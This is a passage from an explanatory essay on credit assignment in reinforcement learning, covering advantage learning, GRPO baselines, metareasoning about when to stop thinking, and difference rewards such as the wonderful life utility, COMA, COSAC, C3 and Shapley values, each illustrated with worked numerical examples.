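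Baird later proposed a variant called advantage learning, which *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) distinguishes from advantage updating. Advantage learning stores one number per action, the value of the state minus the action's magnified shortfall. If the shortfall is multiplied by 100, the driver's totals of 1,000 and 999.98 become 1,000 and 998.

### Can an agent learn differences without learning totals?

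Dayan and Singh pointed out in 1995 that Baird's methods still require the agent to learn total values to find the advantages, even though the advantages should be easier for a neural network to represent. In a task with a penalty for each move, for example, the advantages might only ever be −1, 0 or 1, while the values range from 0 to the greatest distance from the goal.

Learning totals can also lead the agent to worse choices. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) gives an example with two states worth 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 rank the states correctly, but a method that minimises the error in the totals will prefer estimates of 7 and 8, which rank them incorrectly, because each is wrong by 3 instead of 5. Weaver and Baxter saw the same effect in a backgammon program, which lost more and more games during one stretch of training while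 the error in its estimates fell by half.

Their alternative trains the agent on the difference between the two states that could come next. They tested it on a simulated gymnast swinging from a bar, using a model so simple that it could represent only a fairly good strategy or its opposite. Their method learned the good strategy, while the usual method learned the opposite. They had designed the model to make the problem visible. With a rich enough model, accurate totals would also give the correct ranking.

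Dimitri Bertsekas had earlier proposed running two copies of a system side by side and learning the difference in value between their states. Weaver and Baxter object that the agent never has to choose between the states in most of these pairs, and give an example in which fitting those pairs leads it to the wrong action. In the lecture *Rollout and Approximation in Value Space for Stochastic and Continuous Spaces*, Bertsekas (2024) warns that learning differences may not work well when individual steps carry no penalty, as in a game where only the final result counts.

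An agent that can try several actions from the same starting point can more simply score each action against the average. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, used this method to find which of a trained agent's decisions mattered. They compared the reward after each decision with the average reward after randomly chosen alternatives, then replaced the least important decisions with random ones. In 20 small grid worlds with lava to avoid, their ranking did about as well as an older one based on correlations.

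DeepSeek used a similar score to train its R1 language model, released in January 2025. The method, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average score from each. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the others get −0.25. The group average replaces a second network that would estimate the expected score for each question. But if every answer gets the same score, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

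DeepSeek's version also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group. A correct answer then scores 1 if half the answers are correct, but almost 8 if it is the only correct one out of 64. Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that this gives too much weight to very hard and very easy questions, and proposed leaving out the division. Both versions require many attempts from the same starting point, which is easy with a written question but impossible with a real event such as the landslide Jon attends.

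### How many samples are enough?

To be about 95 per cent sure which of two options is better, an agent needs an average difference of roughly two standard errors. This takes about

n = 4 × variance / gap²

paired runs, where the gap is the true difference between the options. With the diner's variance of 20, the numbers are:

| Gap | Paired runs needed | Loss from choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|
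| 1 | 80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | 0.01 |

Decisions between options of nearly equal value take the most runs, although choosing the wrong option loses the least. An agent should therefore decide in advance how small a loss it is willing to ignore. If it ignores losses below 0.5, it can stop after about 320 pairs of runs and take whichever option is ahead.

Checking the results as they come in can also mislead the agent. If it checks after every run and stops as soon as one option leads by two standard errors, it will eventually declare a winner even between two identical options. Procedures that allow constant checking require a larger lead.

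With many options, the agent can save runs by dropping the weak ones early. Statisticians call the task of finding the best option "best-arm identification", after the casino's "one-armed bandit". In successive elimination, the agent simulates every remaining option once per round and drops any whose highest plausible value is below the leader's lowest plausible value. Suppose the best lunch leads one rival by 0.5 and eight others by 5. By the formula above, the agent needs about 320 runs against the close rival but only 4 against each of the others, for a total of 352 instead of the 2,880 needed to give all nine rivals 320 runs. In 2016 Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann published Track-and-Stop, a method that divides the runs among the options so that their expected number approaches the theoretical minimum as the permitted chance of error goes to zero.

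### Stopping when one option is proved better

Hans Berliner applied a similar idea to game-playing programs in 1979. Most chess programs of the time searched to a set depth and gave each move a single score. Berliner's B* search gives each move a pessimistic and an optimistic value, and stops when the pessimistic value of one move is at least as high as the optimistic value of every other move.

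Suppose move A is worth between 3 and 9, move B between 2 and 7, and move C between 1 and 4. The program can search A to try to raise its pessimistic value, or search the other moves to try to lower their optimistic values. If further search narrows A to between 5 and 9 and B to between 2 and 5, the program plays A, because neither B nor C can be worth more. It does this without determining A's exact value or searching C. If there is only one legal move, the program plays it immediately.

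The proof depends on the limits being correct, and in chess they are usually estimates. If two moves are equally good, the program may never separate them, so it also needs a time limit or a tolerance.

B* still puts limits on each option's value separately, which wastes effort when the options share an uncertain part. Suppose the rest of the diner's life has the same unknown value, between 0 and 100, after either lunch, and the karahi adds 9 while the burrito adds 8. The ranges are 9 to 109 and 8 to 108, which overlap until the program has worked out almost all of the diner's future. Limits on the *difference* would show immediately that the karahi is better by 1. Dmytry's paired trees avoid this problem.

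### Is it worth thinking any longer?

These stopping rules require someone to choose a tolerance or a level of confidence. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should instead treat thinking as an action and value it by the difference it makes. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision, compared with acting at once on what it already believes, minus the cost of computing. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

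For a choice between two options, let D be the agent's present estimate of the difference between them and D′ its estimate after one more computation. The value of that computation, if the agent acts straight afterwards, is

E[max(D′, 0)] − max(D, 0) − cost

Suppose the diner thinks the karahi is better than the burrito by 1, but hasn't considered whether a heavy lunch would delay the work report. There is a 20 per cent chance that thinking about this would change the estimate to −4, and an 80 per cent chance that it would change it to +2.25. The average is still 1, so that is the expected gain from ordering the karahi now. If the diner thinks first and switches to the burrito if the estimate falls to −4, the expected gain is 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8. Thinking improves the decision by 0.8, so it is worthwhile if waiting to order reduces the value by 0.3, but not if it reduces it by 1.

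A computation that can't change the choice has no value, however much the agent would learn. If thinking could only move the estimate to 0.5 or 1.5, the diner would order the karahi either way. The formula also distinguishes two kinds of near tie. If D is 0 and more thought would reveal a difference of +5 or −5 with equal probability, thinking is worth 2.5 before subtracting the computation it uses. If it would reveal only +0.01 or −0.01, it is worth 0.005, and the diner may as well choose at random.

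### Thinking about whether to think

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so by the same rule the agent should first work out whether this second computation is worth doing, and so on without end. The problem is hard even at the first of these levels. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that an agent that reasoned perfectly about its own reasoning would often do worse than one that didn't reason about it at all, because of the extra computation.

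The usual approach is to look only one step ahead. The agent assumes that it will act immediately after the next computation, estimates the value with a quick formula like the one above, and doesn't consider whether the formula was worth using. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes another simplification, in which the agent solves several smaller problems that each compare one action with its best alternative.

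Looking only one step ahead can make the agent stop too soon, as *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) points out. Suppose the karahi's estimated lead is 1, and two separate checks could each raise or lower it by 0.8 with equal probability. After one check the lead is 1.8 or 0.2, so the diner still orders the karahi and the check seems worthless. After two bad results the lead is −0.6 and the diner switches. This happens a quarter of the time, so the two checks together are worth 0.15. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.05, the diner should make the first, and the second only if the first goes badly. This plan lowers the payoff by 0.075 on average, which leaves a net gain of 0.075 that the one-step rule misses.

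*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that the one-step rule never recommends another computation when the best possible policy would stop. It also proves that the best policy makes, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, that limit is 0.15/0.05 = 3, and the diner makes 1.5 checks on average.

Looking one step ahead ends the regress in practice, but it doesn't show that the quick formula is worth the computation it takes. A designer can test that by running the agent on many decisions with and without the formula. The designer makes this comparison once, so the agent doesn't have to repeat it for each decision.

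## Do agents trained on differences perform better?

Most direct tests of difference-based rewards come from teams of agents that all learn at once. An agent that works alone can compare two options by simulating both, but in these teams each agent's results also depend on what the others try, so the effect of its own action is very hard to isolate.

Suppose 100 drones each choose one of 200 sites to photograph, and the team scores 1 for every site that at least one drone visits. If the drones choose at random, the team scores about 79 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. One drone's choice changes the score by at most 1. Suppose one drone is comparing site 7, which another drone always visits, with site 8, which no other drone visits. If it learns from the team's score, it has to try each site nearly 90 times to be about 95 per cent sure that site 8 is better.

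A difference reward removes this noise. It is the team's score minus the score for the sites that the other 99 drones visited. Each site counts only once, so a drone earns 0 if it duplicates another's site and 1 if it covers a new one, regardless of which other sites the team visits.

### The wonderful life utility

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which rewards would make a team do well if each agent pursued only its own. Their answer was the wonderful life utility, named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. Let G(z) be the team's score for z, the record of what everybody did. For agent i,

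WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's part set to a fixed value)

Clamping means setting part of the record to a fixed value, often a null action, as if the agent had been absent.

A reward is factored if a change in one agent's action raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's score. The wonderful life utility is factored because its second term doesn't depend on the agent's action. If only that action changes, the reward and the team's score change by the same amount.

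A reward equal to the whole team score is also factored, but it has poor learnability, meaning that it responds weakly to an agent's own action compared with the actions of others. Subtracting the second term removes the effects of what happened at other sites from each drone's reward.

Factoredness concerns one agent changing its action at a time. If two drones visit site 7, both earn 0 there, although the site is covered. Each would do better to find a new site, but if both leave at once, nobody covers site 7.

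### Editing the record

To compute the second term, a program takes the record, clamps one agent's part and scores the result, without simulating how the others would have reacted. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call clamping "fictional" because the edited record may describe something that could never have happened. They consider this a strength, since the designer doesn't need to know how the team would have behaved. For a drone, the calculation only requires checking whether another agent visited its site.

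The resulting credit can mislead if the others did react to the agent's action. Suppose Jacinta, the passer-by at the pond, would save the child with probability 0.8, and Abdullah would do so with probability 0.95 but stands back if she jumps in. When she jumps, deleting only her jump leaves Abdullah on the bank and nobody rescues the child, so she gets a credit of 0.8. When she stands still, clamping her to inaction changes nothing, so she gets 0. She therefore learns to jump, although this lowers the child's chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.8.

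The proof fails here because Abdullah's part of the record depends on what Jacinta does. Wolpert and his co-authors deal with this by clamping everything the agent can influence, which they call its effect set. If we clamp both people, nobody rescues the child in the edited record. Her reward is then 0.8 for jumping and 0.95 for standing still, so Jacinta learns to stand still. Neither number is the difference she makes. Clamping the effect set ranks her actions correctly but can greatly overstate her contribution.

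The designer also has to know which agents influence which others, and this requires some model of the team. If one agent can influence all the others, its effect set is the whole team. Its reward is then the team's score minus a constant, which is as noisy as the score itself.

### Routing packets

In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank tested the method on routers in two small simulated networks. A conventional router sends its packets along the path that is fastest for them and ignores the delay they cause to other traffic. The researchers instead rewarded routers for the difference that all the traffic to one destination made to the total delay. Each packet carried a running sum of these differences, so no central computer had to collect them.

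Over 50 runs at each of three traffic levels, routers with access to the load on every other router had 8.5 to 15 per cent less delay with the difference reward than with shortest-path routing. Routers that had to learn the reward from local observations still had 2 to 6 per cent less. But this second group also relied partly on full information, since at each step a router chose at random between the path it rated best and the path a fully informed shortest-path router would have taken.

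In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2002) tested routing on networks where adding a link can make everyone slower. In their road example, six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel cost of 83. After a connecting road with a low travel cost opens, each driver takes the route that looks best, and everyone's cost rises to 92. In a simulation of the same network with a load of four, the new link raised the average cost from 72.0 to 87.4 with shortest-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with the difference reward. In the worst case they tested, the cost was 32 per cent higher with shortest-path routing than with the difference reward.

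These learners also had help, because a fully informed version of the algorithm made about half of their decisions in the main experiments. Without this help, they did worse than shortest-path routing in a network with many routing choices.

The routing results show that routers do better when they account for other traffic. Because none of the routers learned from the plain team score, the results don't show whether subtracting a clamped score helps.

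### Choosing a night at the bar

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer made that comparison with a version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Every week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x × exp(−x/6) to the team, which is highest when x is 6. There are too many agents for every night to have 6 visitors, so the best arrangement puts 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

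The researchers tried three rewards and averaged the results over 50 runs. The agents took about 6,500 weeks to find the best arrangement when each was rewarded with the team's score. They found it more than 30 times as fast with the wonderful life utility. When only one night counted towards the score, the agents took 1,250 weeks with the team reward, five times as long as with the wonderful life utility.

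The third reward divided each night's value equally among its visitors, and the team's score got worse over time. In a typical run, the team scored 3.25 in week 2,000, compared with 6.01 with the team reward and 13.05 with the wonderful life utility.

To see why, suppose the agents start in the best arrangement. When each night's value is split equally among its visitors, an agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing. It would get exp(−7/6), or 0.31, by joining a night with six visitors, so it moves, and others follow. But the seventh visitor lowers that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. Under the wonderful life utility, the agent would therefore earn −0.03 by moving and about 0 by staying, so it stays.

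In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, the wonderful life utility also did better than the team score on a packing problem. Each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and the team tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, the agents used 3.5 bins on average with the wonderful life utility and 7.8 with the team score.

### From aristocrats to COMA

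A null action isn't always the best value for clamping. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, proposed the aristocrat utility, which compares what an agent did with the average of what it might have done:

AUᵢ = G(z) − E[G with agent i's action drawn at random, everyone else's fixed]

The average is over the agent's own probabilities of choosing each action. Since the average depends only on the others' actions, the reward is still factored. Under some approximations, the reward has the best learnability of any formed by subtracting a function of the others' actions. But subtracting the average can't remove all the noise. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a team's rewards generally can't be both factored and perfectly learnable for every agent.

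The aristocrat utility is difficult to use in practice because an agent that switches to this reward starts to behave differently, which makes the probabilities used to calculate the average out of date. Wolpert and Tumer avoided this by clamping each agent to a fixed average action. In the bar problem, we would replace the agent with one-seventh of a visitor on every night. No agent can take this action, but the program only has to calculate its score. Teams clamped this way did better than teams clamped to absence. In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) later found conditions under which both utilities should perform poorly, but described them as relatively rare.

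In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues published COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which applied the same comparison to neural networks. COMA trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's return for each action an agent could take while the others' actions stay fixed. The agent's credit is the prediction for its actual action minus the average prediction for all its possible actions, each weighted by the agent's current probability of choosing it. This resembles Baird's advantage for a single agent, except that Baird compared each action with the best one.

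The critic has a lot to learn, because 10 agents with 4 actions each have over a million possible combinations of actions. If each action is a whole written message, there are too many alternatives to list.

### Agents that act in turn

Teams of language-model agents often work in sequence, with one agent writing a plan, another writing code and another reviewing it. The later agents read what the earlier ones wrote, so if we held their messages fixed, we would repeat the mistake of leaving Abdullah on the bank. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, hold fixed only what came before an agent acted, and average over the responses of those who come after. If R is the team's reward and aₖ is the action of agent k, the baseline is

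bₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

and the agent's credit is

Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

Suppose a planner is equally likely to write a good plan or a poor one. The code works 90 per cent of the time after a good plan and 50 per cent of the time after a poor one, and the team's reward is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The planner's baseline is the average reward, 0.7, so a good plan gets a credit of +0.2 and a poor one −0.2. After a good plan, the coder's baseline is 0.9, so working code gets +0.1 and broken code −0.9. If the plan is good and the code works, the two credits add up to 0.3, which is the reward minus the team's average. The credits always add up this way, because each baseline after the first is added in the previous agent's credit and subtracted in that agent's own credit.

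Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, among all rewards of the form R − b where b may depend only on earlier actions, the one with this baseline, bₖ, has the smallest expected square, averaged over what the later agents do. This is because b is a fixed number once the earlier actions are fixed, and the number with the smallest mean squared distance from a random quantity is that quantity's mean. Since any such b leaves the ranking of the agent's actions unchanged, the agent loses nothing by using the one that removes the most variation.

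Computing the averages directly still takes a lot of computation, so COSAC approximates them. It uses a batch of real runs to fit the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent. The terms for earlier agents are the same in both halves of the credit, so they cancel. For later agents, it samples imaginary continuations and scores them with the fitted sum instead of the real reward. The credit is unbiased if the fit is exact, though the bound that Deshmukh and colleagues prove on its variance grows with the number of later agents.

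In simulated teams with four actions per agent, COSAC helped only when the team was large enough. These figures are average shortfalls from the best possible reward during training, on a normalised scale where lower is better:

| | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

With two agents, there is little noise from teammates to remove, and the errors in COSAC's fit outweigh the benefit.

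The fit can also fail when the reward depends on how the agents' actions combine. In one game, two agents each pick one of four numbered actions. The team gains 1 if both numbers are odd or both are even, and loses 1 otherwise. No sum of separate terms for each agent's action can represent this reward. COSAC's shortfall was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 for the shared reward. When Deshmukh and colleagues added terms for pairs of actions, the shortfall fell to 0.084, but the number of such terms can grow very quickly in larger teams.

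They then trained teams of small language models. Four agents answered science questions in turn, and the team earned a reward when they agreed on the correct answer. Over ten questions, COSAC's shortfall during training was 17 per cent lower than the shared reward's. On ten programming tasks, with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, it was 61 per cent lower. The second result is weak because one task produced 81 per cent of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24 per cent. In 22 of 30 paired runs, both methods reached the same final reward, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

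### Re-running the conversation

Wolpert and his colleagues had good reason to edit the record, because a designer usually can't return the world to an earlier state. But if a team communicates only in text and the log contains everything its members read, the designer can go back to any message, replace it and let the later agents respond. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed this into a method called C3 in *The Trace Is the State*. For each message, C3 samples alternatives from the same agent, continues the conversation from each one to the end several times, and scores each alternative against the average result of the others.

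The estimates are unbiased, so they can serve as a standard for methods that need less computation. Chen and colleagues studied a team with one agent that plans and one that solves mathematics problems, and ranked alternative messages using 16 re-runs for each. Rankings from 4 fresh re-runs had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. For a critic trained on the same data, the correlation was only 0.29.

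*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes another approach, removing an agent and measuring how much the team's reward falls. This discourages agents from relying on others to do the work. But if the solver receives an empty message where a plan would normally be, it may do worse than it would have done working alone, and the fall in reward would then overstate the planner's contribution. Chen and colleagues prove that more runs can't remove this bias. The bias is the same for every message the planner could have written, so it cancels when we compare those messages, as any fixed baseline does, but not when we compare the planner's contribution with the solver's.

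After training with C3, the pair solved 82.8 per cent of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 74.5 per cent when both agents received one score for the whole run and 69.3 per cent with a critic. Each method used eight complete runs per problem. In C3, these were two plans with four solutions each, so the same runs could be used to compare both the plans and the solutions.

Deshmukh and colleagues found the opposite in their simulated teams, where C3 had a larger shortfall than the shared reward at every team size. They gave each method the same number of reward evaluations, and C3 used so many on re-runs that it updated the agents less often. Re-running takes more computation as teams grow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the computation needed rises with both the length of the log and the number of messages.

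Even when credit is assigned accurately, an action may have little effect to measure. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs of a team's first message in half and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking of the alternatives. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent team but 0.01 in a chain of ten agents, mainly because the first message hardly affected the chain's final answer, though the noise had also roughly doubled. C3 also loses its guarantee if the agents change something outside the log, such as a live website, that the designer can't restore.

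### Why not share the credit fairly?

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the best-known alternative. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the team's score when it joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. If two drones visit the same site, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets ½. The values always add up to the team's score, whereas the wonderful life utility gives both drones 0. A manager who dismissed every drone with a score of 0 would lose the site, so the Shapley value is a better guide to who shares responsibility for a result.

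The Shapley value is a worse reward for learning than wonderful life utility because it isn't factored, meaning that an agent can increase its own reward without helping the team. Suppose a drone can join another at a site worth 1 or cover an empty site worth 0.4. Its Shapley value is 0.5 for joining and 0.4 for covering the empty site, so a drone trained on it learns to join, which adds nothing to the team's total. Wonderful life utility is 0 for joining and 0.4 for the empty site, so a drone trained on that learns to cover the empty site.

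The bar experiment had in effect already tested Shapley values. The visitors on a given night are interchangeable, so their Shapley values must be equal and add up to the night's value. Each visitor's Shapley value is therefore the same equal share that made the team's score decline.

Shapley values also take more computation than difference rewards. An exact calculation needs the score of every possible group of agents, which is 1,024 groups for a team of 10 and about 10³⁰ for a team of 100. Difference rewards need only the scores of the full team and of the team without each agent in turn, which is 11 scores for a team of 10 and 101 for a team of 100. Averaging over a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team makes Shapley values practical, but each order still requires about as many scores as a full set of difference rewards. If each score requires rerunning a team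 of language models, even ten orders would take about ten times as long as difference rewards.
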